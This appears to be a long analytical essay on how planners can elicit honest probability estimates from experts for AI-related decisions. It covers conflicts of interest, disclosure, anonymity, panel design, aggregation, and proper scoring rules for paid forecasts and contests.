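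Experts should declare their stakes: employer, shares, grants, public positions on the policy in question, and whether a high answer would create work for their team. Research on energy forecasts gives another reason not to rely on employer alone. In *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues (2015) found that experts' type of employer did not affect their central estimates of future solar power costs, although earlier research on nuclear power had found an effect. In *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016) report that private-sector experts were generally more confident than academics and public-sector experts across several energy technologies.

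A declaration of interests doesn't correct a skewed answer, and some people will leave things out, but it lets the planner report the groups separately. If the experts who would bear a delay have a median of 8% and the others have a median of 20%, readers should see both figures. An average would hide the gap, whether the gap comes from interest or from inside knowledge.

Mixing people with opposing interests is hard because few qualified people agree to take part. SaferAI invited 20 experts to its pilot and 11 accepted, but only seven finished, and the researchers excluded two of those for misreading the question. For the larger study it approached 43 and recruited nine, a panel small enough that one refusal can upset the balance of interests.

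### What to tell them about the use

Research on doctors offers a rare direct view of the gap between what experts believe and what they report. *Discussing prognosis* (2011), an article in the medical magazine I.M. Matters, describes research on 300 cancer patients referred to hospices, whose doctors gave a private estimate of survival and the estimate they would tell the patient. The two matched for 37% of patients. Doctors would give a more optimistic estimate to 28%, a more pessimistic one to 12%, and none to the rest. Most of these doctors presumably meant to be kind, so experts can change the estimates they report to an audience even when nobody stands to make money from it.

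The closest experiment to varying the stated use of experts' judgments involved forensic experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the pay was $400 and the manipulation was a 15-minute talk with a lawyer who claimed to represent one side.

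The experts scored each offender on two scales, including the PCL-R, a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits. In all three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts if scores follow a bell curve. Not every expert was biased, but UVA Health, the University of Virginia's medical centre, reports that most opposing pairs of experts differed by more than chance could explain.

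This is strong evidence that knowing who will use an answer can change it. But the experts heard a lawyer's pep talk as well as learning whom they worked for, so a single neutral sentence in an AI survey about how the answers will be used might have a much smaller effect. We also can't tell from the scores whether the experts knowingly shaded their answers.

In a more recent experiment, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to be told that they were working for the defence, the court or the accessory prosecution, which represents the victim. Ratings of a witness statement's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups. But the participants' reasoning did show the bias, as the defence group put more weight on evidence against the statement than the prosecution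 group did. The researchers had planned for 206 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect on the ratings.

Half the participants used a structured method in which they listed the competing explanations, checked each piece of evidence against all of them, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also review earlier experiments in which telling people to consider both sides did not remove the bias, and one in which letters from opposing parties did not create any bias. More careful reasoning therefore does not reliably remove the bias, and a planner should read the experts' written reasons even when their numbers look balanced.

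Telling experts how their answers will be used can also change who agrees to answer. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 American forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for either side or the court, 20% would refuse everyone, 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and none would refuse only the defence. On a nine-point scale, support for the death penalty averaged 3.3 among those who would work for anyone, 2.7 among those who would refuse everyone, and 2.0 among those who would refuse only the prosecution.

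An AI company could lose its sharpest critics in the same way if it announces that a panel will help clear a model for release. A planner can at least measure the loss by asking one or two background questions in the invitation, before describing the panel's purpose, and then comparing the answers of people who stay with those of people who leave.

There are roughly three options for the description itself. Under full disclosure, experts learn what decision their answers will inform and what level would trigger it. Anthropic partly did this in its staff survey by naming the ruling at the start. Experts can then make an informed choice about whether to take part, and they may take more care, but an engineer also learns exactly how far she would need to distort her answer to influence the decision. Neutral disclosure names the decision without suggesting which answer would be welcome, for example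 "Your answers will inform a decision about safeguards." This is fair to the experts, but insiders can often work out what it leaves out.

The third option is to name the decision but withhold the trigger level until everyone has answered. Take the engineer from the earlier example, who earns up to $100 for accuracy and gains $4 if her answer stays below the line. When she knows the line is at 50%, she will shade her answer by up to 20 points. Now suppose she thinks the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each point she takes off her answer lowers the chance of crossing it by one percentage point, which is worth four cents. That is a steady stake of *b* = −$4, and the best shift is

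*b*/(2*m*) = −4/200 = −2 percentage points.

When the threshold is hidden, every expert with these incentives shades their answer by about two points, including those who would have been honest had they known the threshold was far from their estimate. But nobody shades by 20 points. Hiding the threshold protects less if experts can guess it, and companies that publish their safety policies may have already revealed it. The protection also depends on the pay for accuracy.

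Withholding the level is not deception if the invitation says that something is missing, why, and when the experts will learn it. The experts should also be able to withdraw their answers afterwards, though the planner needs to record how many do, since people may withdraw for strategic reasons. Lying about the use, as in the forensic experiment, is much harder to justify in a real decision. An engineer might unknowingly help to release something she considers dangerous, and staff who found out would have little reason to trust the next survey. With enough respondents, a planner can vary the description at random and see whether the answers change.

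### Signed or anonymous answers

Economists have decades of both signed and anonymous forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the best-known anonymous source, the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The bank publishes a list of recent contributors but never links a name to a forecast, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each forecaster has a confidential number, so researchers can follow the same person over time.

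*Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* notes that the survey's forecasters, unlike those who sign their work, have no public track record, which might give them less reason to behave strategically. Gemmi and Valchev, in *Biased Surveys*, still found signs of strategic behaviour in surveys of professional forecasters. Individuals reacted too strongly to private information and too weakly to public information, as people would if they wanted to stand out. Forecasts made without strategic incentives did not show this pattern.

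Slides for the same project, also called *Biased surveys*, use data from the Philadelphia survey and estimate that honest beliefs were 30–100% less spread out than the reported forecasts. That range is very wide, since at 100% the forecasters would not have disagreed at all. The estimate also comes from a model of their incentives, not from an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to sign their forecasts or stay anonymous. A likely explanation for the gap between beliefs and reports is the habit Marinovic and colleagues described, of sending an anonymous survey the forecast already prepared for publication.

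This suggests that anonymity in AI surveys works best on questions the experts haven't answered in public, such as whether a particular model could find a particular kind of software flaw.

It is also hard to keep answers anonymous in a small panel. Murray and colleagues published their experts' estimates and written reasons without names, but listed most of the participants separately. In a field where the experts know each other, a colleague might recognise an argument. If the experts work for the company that will use the answers, an outside organisation should hold the key that links names to numbers, which is needed to check later whose forecasts were accurate.

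### Wording the questions

Calling a survey "Is this model safe to release?" reminds experts what is at stake before they reach the first question. A neutral title, such as "Estimates of model performance on research tasks", describes the same questions without suggesting an answer. A neutral title is easy to write, but insiders will still know what the survey is for, and a title that is too vague can confuse everyone else.

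Leaving the expert few choices about what to estimate matters more. The bias in the forensic experiment was smaller on the second scale, the Static-99R, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. Even on that scale, experts can choose how to present the result. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes how defence evaluators tended to favour five-year reoffending rates and comparisons with ordinary offenders, while prosecution evaluators tended to favour ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk offenders. A question about AI should therefore fix the time period, comparison and format in advance.

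SaferAI's pilot did not tell experts how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, or whether the language model could solve the test task once or every time. The experts wanted to know these details, and some made slightly different assumptions when they answered. SaferAI's later *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* settled the last point by specifying that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten. Loose wording causes honest disagreement, but it also lets someone with a stake in the result choose the reading that suits them. Before anyone sees the answers, researchers should also set rules for excluding people who misread a question. Otherwise, they could exclude people based on their own preferences.

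Experts should normally be free to give any percentage. Suppose a survey offers three bands, 0–10%, 10–50% and 50–100%, and the analyst records the midpoint of the chosen band. If an engineer who believes 52% ticks the middle band, the analyst will record 30% instead of 75%. Understating her belief by about two points lowers her recorded answer by 45. If she could give any percentage, she would have to write down 30% herself to get the same result.

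Bands make more sense than precise figures for very rare events, because few people can tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 300,000. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework for AI risk that produces banded estimates and documents the assumptions and uncertainty behind them. A planner can often get the advantages of both by collecting numbers and sorting them into bands afterwards.

Splitting a contested question into steps makes it harder for experts to steer the estimate toward a result they want. An engineer who wants the estimated risk to stay under a limit can easily give a low enough answer to a single question. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors, and few people could work out in their heads which combination of answers would keep the total under the limit. Individual steps are also easier to estimate, and they show where experts disagree.

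But even though splitting hides the size of the effect, the engineer still knows that lower numbers generally mean less risk, and small shifts compound when the analyst multiplies the steps. SaferAI's methodology paper adds that a detailed list of steps will miss some routes to the same harm, which an expert judging the whole outcome might have allowed for. Experts may also picture different routes, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack.

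Giving each step to a different group would stop any one expert from controlling the total. SaferAI kept the same experts throughout because estimating one factor helps with the next. Showing experts the total their answers imply lets them catch honest mistakes, but it also lets them adjust their answers towards the result they want, so the planner should keep the answers from before and after.

### Running the panel

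Traditional Delphi studies often repeat their rounds until the experts roughly agree. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", which doesn't aim for agreement. In the ransomware study it worked as follows:

1. Each expert studied the attack and a series of test tasks of increasing difficulty. Taking each task in turn as the hardest one an AI model could solve, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two bounds, along with their reasons.
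2. The experts met online to discuss one another's estimates and reasons, with superforecasters running the session.
3. Each expert gave a second, final set of estimates alone.
4. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's final numbers and combined them by computer simulation.

The two studies differed greatly in scale.

| | Pilot | Ransomware study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts approached | 20 | 43 |
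| Experts behind the final figures | 5 on the harder tasks | 9 |
| Estimates per expert and round | 5 | 50 |
| Time | One two-hour workshop | Weeks or months |

The four-number question is meant to reduce overconfidence. Instead of asking for a range at a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, the IDEA method lets experts choose the bounds first and then state their confidence. Someone far from the rest of the group should usually be less certain, so SaferAI checked whether experts with unusual estimates also gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check compares experts only with their peers, who could all be wrong.

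These ranges also give an expert with a stake another way to move the result. For quantities such as the number of attacks, SaferAI used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

Suppose, to simplify, that the expert's bounds are the ends of the distribution. With a lowest value of 10 attacks, a best guess of 20 and a highest value of 60, the mean is 25. If the expert raises only the highest value, to 180, the mean rises to 45. Her best guess hasn't changed, and she can defend the higher bound as humility. Reviewers should therefore examine the bounds as closely as the best guesses.

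The private first round does more to address stakes, because it records each expert's answer before they hear from anyone else. Written reasons also help, since an expert who skews an answer has to invent and defend an argument for it. SaferAI once tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and a modest shift backed by a good argument would be harder to spot.

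Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also pressure experts to agree. In the pilot, SaferAI split the experts into two groups, and their estimates for the first and easiest task quickly converged. The four members of one group began between 27% and 35% and ended at 28% or 29%. In the other group, one expert began at 75%, saw that two colleagues had said about 25%, and dropped to 30%. This expert gave no written reason, so the discussion may have corrected a mistake or just made it uncomfortable to disagree.

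By the fourth task, the two groups' estimates had moved far apart. The three remaining members of the first group ended at 55% (raised from an initial 40%), 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of the second ended at 33%. The first group came to think that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help unskilled criminals. The second thought that puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of real malware. These may be sincere conclusions, but an expert's final answer probably depended partly on which group they had joined.

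A manager's presence would make this worse, since an engineer may not want to defend 60% after her boss has argued for 20%. SaferAI put people from the same organisation in different groups, which helps. A planner can also remove names from the first-round answers, ask for arguments for the highest and lowest estimates before anyone defends one in the middle, and publish the estimates from both rounds.

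### Combining the answers

Suppose ten experts on a panel of eleven believe 4%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 11%, 13%, 15% and 17%, an average of 10%, and the eleventh believes 30%. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 11.8%. The eleventh expert wants to move the mean towards 30%, and her best option is to report 100%.

| What the experts report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 11.8% | 10% |
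| The expert who believes 30% reports 100% | 18.2% | 10% |
| Only the expert who believes 4% lies, reporting 100% | 20.5% | 11% |
| Everyone subtracts three points | 8.8% | 7% |

The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't move when someone already above it raises their answer. An expert can shift it only by crossing to the other side, and here that moves it by only one point. If she only wants to bring the panel's median closer to her own belief, she can't gain by lying.

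The median limits exaggeration, but it can also discard useful information. The expert who believes 30% may be the only one who has seen the new model, and the median ignores how far her answer is above the others. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging, which gives 10.7% here, also limits exaggeration but discards the same information.

A single answer can also move the median a lot when a panel splits into camps. The five final answers to the fourth task in SaferAI's pilot were 33%, 33%, 55%, 60% and 60%, with a median of 55% and a mean of 48%. If the expert in the middle had said 35%, the median would have fallen by 20 points and the mean by only four. An expert in that position who wants a low figure has a strong reason to report a number below their real estimate. A planner should publish the individual answers, or at least both the mean and the median.

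In a risk model that multiplies the probabilities of several steps, the analyst must also choose whether to combine the experts' answers before or after multiplying. SaferAI gave its nine experts equal weight and took all the factors in each simulated run from one expert, which keeps that expert's answers consistent with one another. Suppose an attack has five steps, eight experts give each step a 50% chance, and the ninth exaggerates each to 80%. The eight imply an overall chance of 3.1% and the ninth implies 33%, so the average is 6.4%, about double the 3.1% they would give without the exaggeration. Averaging the experts' answers for each step before multiplying gives 4.3%, while the median of the nine overall chances stays at 3.1%.

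None of these methods can remove a stake that most of the panel shares. If everyone on the panel works for the company and would rather avoid a delay, all the answers shift down and so does the median, as in the last row of the table. Adding more colleagues with the same interest only makes the wrong answer look more precise. The planner needs some experts who don't share the stake, and has to report their answers separately, because a few outsiders would barely move the median of a panel made up mostly of insiders.

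## Paying for accuracy when the question will be settled

If a question will resolve within a year or two, a planner can pay experts based on the accuracy of their answers. The money gives them a reason to think hard, and it makes experts with a small stake in the answer less tempted to skew it.

Few AI surveys have paid respondents for accuracy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier surveys, including two by Grace and colleagues, for paying people the same amount however accurate they were. A respondent who rushed, or who used the survey to express a preference, earned as much as one who took care. The criticism is fair for short-range questions, but the best-known questions in those surveys concern events that may be decades away, and few people will work harder now for a payment that far off.

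The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asks AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists five or six questions a month. Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

### How LEAP pays its panel

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, earning about $227 an hour. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, earning about $56 an hour.

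These fees reward people for taking part, which is how most panels pay. The Social Science Prediction Platform, for example, pays its panellists $200 every six months if they complete at least 80% of the surveys, according to its *About the Forecasting Panel*. LEAP adds prizes for accuracy, with a different scoring rule for each type of question.

| What the question asks for | Example from LEAP | Scoring rule | Report with the best expected score |
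|---|---|---|---|
| A probability | Whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by a given date | Brier score | The expert's probability |
| Quantiles | The highest AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | S-score | The expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles |
| A single number | The share of the panel that will call a given weakness of AI serious in 2030 | Squared error | The expert's mean |

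Under the S-score, an expert reports *q* as her estimate of the τ quantile, where τ = 0.25 for the 25th percentile. She loses τ(*x* − *q*) if the outcome *x* is above *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *x*) if it is below.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 75% chance that the best AI model will score below 30 on some test next year, so her 75th percentile is 30. If she raises her report by one point, she loses an extra 0.25 when the score is below 30 and saves 0.75 when it is above. Her expected extra loss (0.75 × 0.25) and her expected saving (0.25 × 0.75) are both about 0.19, so she has nothing to gain by changing her report.

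This rule also penalizes stretching a range to move the result. If the engineer reports 60 instead of 30 and the model scores 20, her loss rises from 2.5 to 10.

Squared error rewards an expert for reporting her mean, which can be far from her median. If she gives equal probability to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200, her mean is 60 and her median is 30. A planner who wants the median should score the absolute error instead. This works only for quantities, because absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule for probabilities.

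LEAP also gives prizes in each wave for the best written reasons. People and language models judge them together, and LEAP keeps the criteria secret so that participants can't write to please the judges. The prizes encourage experts to share what they know, but do less to encourage honest forecasts, because an expert can still write a good argument for a probability that differs from what she believes.

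Some panellists waive questions on which they have inside information. This is sensible, since an accuracy prize would otherwise reward someone at an AI company for revealing what she knows about its next model. But it removes the best-informed people from those questions, and it gives an insider with bad news an acceptable reason not to answer. A planner should record how many people waive each question and where they work.

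The need to score answers can also change a study's questions. On general AI progress, LEAP asked what share of its own panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, the blogger titotal recommended replacing that question with a direct one about the probability of progress and adding questions that can be scored.

### How much honesty the money can buy

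By the formula given earlier, an expert does best by shifting her report *b*/(2*m*) away from her belief, where *b* is what moving the report from 0% to 100% is worth to her and *m* is what a perfect forecast earns. LEAP asks about 66 questions a year, so if it turned the whole $2,000 fee into accuracy pay, *m* would be about $30 per question. Her report would then stay within five points of her belief only if *b* were no more than $3.

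A large panel does more than the payment to discourage experts from slanting their answers. If LEAP published the average of 339 answers, $30 would be enough to discourage even an expert who valued moving that average from 0% to 100% at about $1,000. That covers someone with a mild preference about AI policy, but not an engineer whose bonus depends on a panel of five.

A planner with a fixed budget could put more of it on the contested question. Paying $2,000 on one question instead of $30 on each of 66 keeps the shift within five points for a stake of up to $200, but it also lets the experts see which answer matters.

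Delay weakens the payment further, because a stake often pays off at once, while accuracy pay arrives only when the question resolves. *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024; experiment described below) assumes that people value money due in a year at 80% of its face value. At that annual rate, $100 due in five years is worth $33 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $11.

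An expert's investments can also distort her answers, even if nobody acts on the survey. Suppose she owns shares in an AI company, and the shares will fall if progress stalls. She might insure herself against that loss by reporting a lower chance of fast progress than she believes, so that her accuracy payment is highest when her shares do badly. With $30 at risk this is hardly worth the trouble, but it becomes more tempting as the planner raises the payment.

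### Contests that reward only the best score

Organisers often prefer one large prize to hundreds of small payments because it attracts attention and needs only one bank transfer. But a single prize changes forecasters' incentives, because a good score earns nothing unless it beats everyone else's.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who each care about both their own score and a bonus for beating the other. When the bonus matters enough to them, both typically do best by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

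Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she scores better than her rival only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which she believes is 80% likely.

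With a $100 prize, exaggerating by 15 points raises her expected winnings from $20 to $80. If the organisers instead paid her $100 × (1 − Brier score), the same exaggeration would cost her $2.25 on average. Her rival can reason in the same way, so both may report probabilities close to 100% for an event that neither considers certain.

Some forecasters in real contests choose their probabilities to improve their chance of winning. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball games told the organiser, Kaggle, that he had modelled the games, then modelled what his competitors would probably submit, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The rules allowed this, but the organisers received probabilities chosen for that purpose, and he spent effort on his competitors that could have gone into the forecasts.

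Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers could encourage LEAP forecasters to distort their answers. The risk depends on how heavily the prizes favour the top few places and how many questions count towards them. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions about quantities. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she answered honestly, but could raise that to 16.2% by distorting one answer and 17.3% by distorting two. With more than about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

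Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding questions to a contest does not guarantee that everyone will report honestly. A forecaster who is far ahead of the field has a reason to protect her lead by hedging, which means reporting probabilities closer to 50% than she believes.

Suppose a contest has 48 yes-or-no questions. One expert knows which answer to each question has a 70% chance of being right. Her rivals know nothing and always say 50%, so they score 0.25 per question whatever happens.

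| What the leader reports | She loses if the likelier answer is wrong on | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (her belief) | 20 or more questions | 5.7% |
| 60% (hedged) | 22 or more questions | 1.5% |

Hedging worsens her expected score, but it also makes the score less variable, so an unlucky run is less likely to lose her the prize. Monroe and colleagues show that such a leader gains by hedging however many questions there are. For example, with at least 32 questions, a leader who knows the true chances are 90% does better by reporting 70% throughout than by reporting anything very close to 90%. With many questions her gain is tiny, since she would almost certainly have won anyway. But when there is only one prize, she has no reason to refuse even a tiny gain, and her forecasts are still 20 points off.

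Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters in a contest will report roughly what they believe if each thinks the contest is close and neither can predict the other's answers. They expect exaggeration to return when there are more than two strong competitors, because each has to beat the best of all the others. They suggest revealing less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or behind.

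They also conjecture that a contest with many questions will usually identify the best forecaster, even if the forecasts are distorted. A planner could therefore use a contest to choose whom to hire, then pay the winners differently for the probabilities that matter.

Exaggeration may do less damage once a planner averages the answers. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average is more accurate with exaggerated forecasts than with honest ones, probably because simple averages tend to be too cautious. But they argue that better methods of combining forecasts already correct for this caution and work best with honest answers.

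Contests also discourage people from sharing information. Sempere and Lawsen describe a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, in which so few people forecast in the first round that the organisers began to require at least three written comments from each participant. One leading forecaster told them he now commented less, especially when money was at stake, because sharing his reasoning helped his competitors. LEAP, by contrast, encourages forecasters to share their reasoning by awarding prizes for written reasons.

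### Lotteries that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest if forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. A forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, but she can only win or lose, so many different reports will give her the same result. They therefore propose choosing the winner partly by chance.

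In their Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism (ELF), every forecaster starts with an equal chance of the prize, and the organiser adjusts that chance for accuracy. With *n* forecasters, and *R* standing for 1 minus the Brier score, a forecaster's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (her *R* − the average *R* of the others).

The chances always add up to 100%. She can't affect the other forecasters' scores, so all she can do is maximise her own expected score, and she does that by being honest. In the example with a rival who reports 90%, the two kinds of contest give her very different incentives:

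| Her report (belief: 80%) | Expected chance of winning if the best score wins | Expected chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

Another advantage of ELF over direct payments is that it works regardless of a forecaster's attitude to risk. Someone paid directly who dislikes financial risk may shade her report towards 50% to make her pay more predictable. Under ELF, she can only win or lose a single prize, so she always prefers a higher chance of winning.

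A simpler scheme, which sets each forecaster's chance of winning equal to her share of the total score, fails because it rewards her for shifting her forecast towards the less likely outcome. The total depends on what happens, so a point of accuracy raises her chance of winning more under one outcome than under the other.

ELF's weakness is that honesty hardly affects anyone's chance of winning in a large panel. The formula gives each forecaster the same incentive as a direct payment of *m* = prize/*n*. With a $10,000 prize and 339 experts, *m* is about $29 if the prize covers a single question, or about 45 cents per question if it covers the 66 that LEAP asks in a year. The lottery removes a contest's incentive to exaggerate, but it offers very little protection against an outside stake.

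The single lottery also often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster, because with *n* forecasters, even a perfect one's chance of winning can't exceed 2/*n*. Witkowski and colleagues propose a second version, I-ELF, which runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

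I-ELF is guaranteed to reward honesty only if forecasters treat the questions as independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change their beliefs about another. AI questions rarely meet this condition. If models improve faster than expected at mathematics, they will probably also improve faster at programming, and companies will probably invest more. ELF still rewards honesty when questions are linked, so it is the safer choice for an AI panel.

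### Adjustments that break a good rule

Organisers often adjust Brier scores to make them fairer or to keep people active, but an adjustment that looks sensible can make the rule improper. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem in the scoring used by Good Judgment Open and several other forecasting sites. These sites averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores and multiplied the result by her participation rate, the share of the time the question was open during which she had a forecast in place.

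The problem appears when a question can close early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in exactly two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, and the question closes with a "no" after a year. If it does happen, the first two weeks are the question's whole life, so a forecaster's early report *r* counts in full. If it doesn't, those two weeks make up only 2/52 of her score. Once the two weeks have passed she can safely report 0%, so her expected loss is

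0.1(1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*².

This is smallest at *r* = 74%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets her best expected score by saying 74%.

Many AI questions have this form, such as whether a company will release a certain model by December. Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the early forecasts looked much too high. They doubt this was deliberate, since forecasters can learn from their scores what earns points without knowing why. The remedy is to divide the sum of the daily scores by the question's scheduled length, so that each day has the same weight whether or not the question closes early.

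Late payment can cause the same distortion even when the scoring formula is proper. Suppose the engineer thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening very soon, and the question will otherwise close in five years. If she values a dollar due in five years at 33 cents, payment after a "no" is worth only a third as much to her as the same payment after a "yes", and she maximizes her expected payoff by reporting 57%. One forecaster whom Sempere and Lawsen quote admitted to thinking this way about a question on antitrust lawsuits. He expected points soon if the answer was yes, and didn't expect to care about his score by the time the question could resolve as no. A planner can avoid this by paying everyone on the scheduled closing date, even if the event happens in the first week.

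Comparing scores across questions creates another problem. Some questions are harder than others, so LEAP adjusts its scores using the mean and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, before awarding prizes. Murphy and colleagues left the full details to later updates. Subtracting the panel's average score from everyone's is harmless, but dividing by the spread of the panel's scores on the same question can do a lot of harm.

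Suppose half the panel puts an event at 5% and the other half at 15%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.0225, a gap of 0.02. If it does, their scores are 0.9025 and 0.7225, a gap nine times as large. Dividing scores by their spread therefore makes an error count nine times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. An expert who believes the probability is 10% would get the best expected score by reporting about 1%. LEAP can avoid this by fixing the scale before the outcome is known, for example from the spread of scores on similar past questions.

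Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip any question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because answering would worsen her expected average. If a site instead adds up scores relative to the crowd, she gains by copying the crowd's average on questions she knows nothing about. LEAP promises that answering a question will never reduce anyone's chance of a prize, which removes the reason to skip hard ones.

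### What payment does to people's answers

Some of the clearest evidence that payment changes answers comes from an inflation forecasting experiment by Drobot and colleagues (results updated August 2025). They copied the main parts of a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks American households what inflation will be over the next year. One group received a flat fee of $2 at once and $4 about a year later. Others could earn $10 for a perfect forecast, with the bonus halving for each percentage point of error. The researchers set the amounts so that both groups could expect to earn about the same.

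The average forecast was 6.1% in the flat-fee group and 2.7% in the group paid for accuracy, which was closer to what professional forecasters expected. Forecasts in the group paid for accuracy also varied about a third less from person to person, and the gap between men's and women's answers in the flat-fee group disappeared.

Drobot and colleagues attribute the change mainly to attention and effort. People paid for accuracy took longer and gave fewer round numbers, but they reported looking up little more information than the other participants, so they apparently thought harder about what they already knew. The experiment shows that payment can reduce carelessness. Because participants had no obvious stake in the survey's results, it doesn't show whether payment would make people honest when they have a reason to distort their answers.

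The scoring rule may also explain part of the difference. Suppose someone thinks inflation has an 80% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 13%. Without accuracy pay, she might report the average, 5%, but with it she does best by reporting 3%. Both answers are honest, but they describe different features of her beliefs.

The experiment also asked people to assign probabilities to ranges of inflation after they had seen official forecasts. People paid for accuracy moved their answers much more towards those forecasts, with an estimated rate of learning about three times as high in the cleanest comparison. But this task paid $10 times the probability a person gave to the correct range. Someone who believed one range had a 60% chance and another had 40% could expect $5.20 for reporting those probabilities and $6 for putting 100% on the first range. The paid answers may therefore have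 looked more confident partly because overstating confidence raised the expected payment.

AI experts might respond less to payment than these households did. Drobot and colleagues review earlier studies in which payment made no apparent difference to forecasts of recessions or unemployment, and one in which professional forecasters did well without it. Professional forecasters have a reputation to protect, as do many AI experts, though reputation may matter less in an anonymous survey.

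Explaining a payment scheme in detail can make answers worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) ran a laboratory test of a rule that bases a person's chance of winning a fixed prize on their Brier score. They told participants the true probability of an event, so any other report was a mistake. Participants who saw exactly how each report would change their chances misreported more often than those who were told only that honesty gave them the best chance. The wrong reports tended to err towards 50%.

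The payoffs are part of the reason. Suppose the probability is 30%. An honest report gives a 51% chance of the prize if the event happens and 91% if it doesn't. Reporting 40% changes these to 64% and 84%. This lowers the overall chance of winning, because the expected gain is 3.9 points and the expected loss is 4.9. But it can look like a good deal to someone who sees a gain of 13 points in one case and a loss of only seven in the other, and overlooks that the loss comes 70% of the time.

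These participants had no stake in the answer, and the researchers had already given them the probability, so finding it took no effort. Dishonesty or carelessness therefore can't easily explain the extra errors, which came from misunderstanding the payment formula. AI experts are probably more comfortable with such formulas, but many have never used a scoring rule. A planner can tell them that reporting what they believe gives them the best expected payment, and provide the formula to anyone who asks.

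## Scoring answers against other forecasters when no outcome is available

Paying experts for accuracy fails on some of the most important questions about AI. Suppose a study promises to pay experts in 2100 according to how accurately they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by then. An expert can collect only if humanity survives, so she earns the most by reporting 0%, whatever she believes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes the same problem in a firm that asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt.

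Other questions never resolve because they concern a choice nobody made. If a government delays the release of an AI model, nobody will see what an immediate release would have done.

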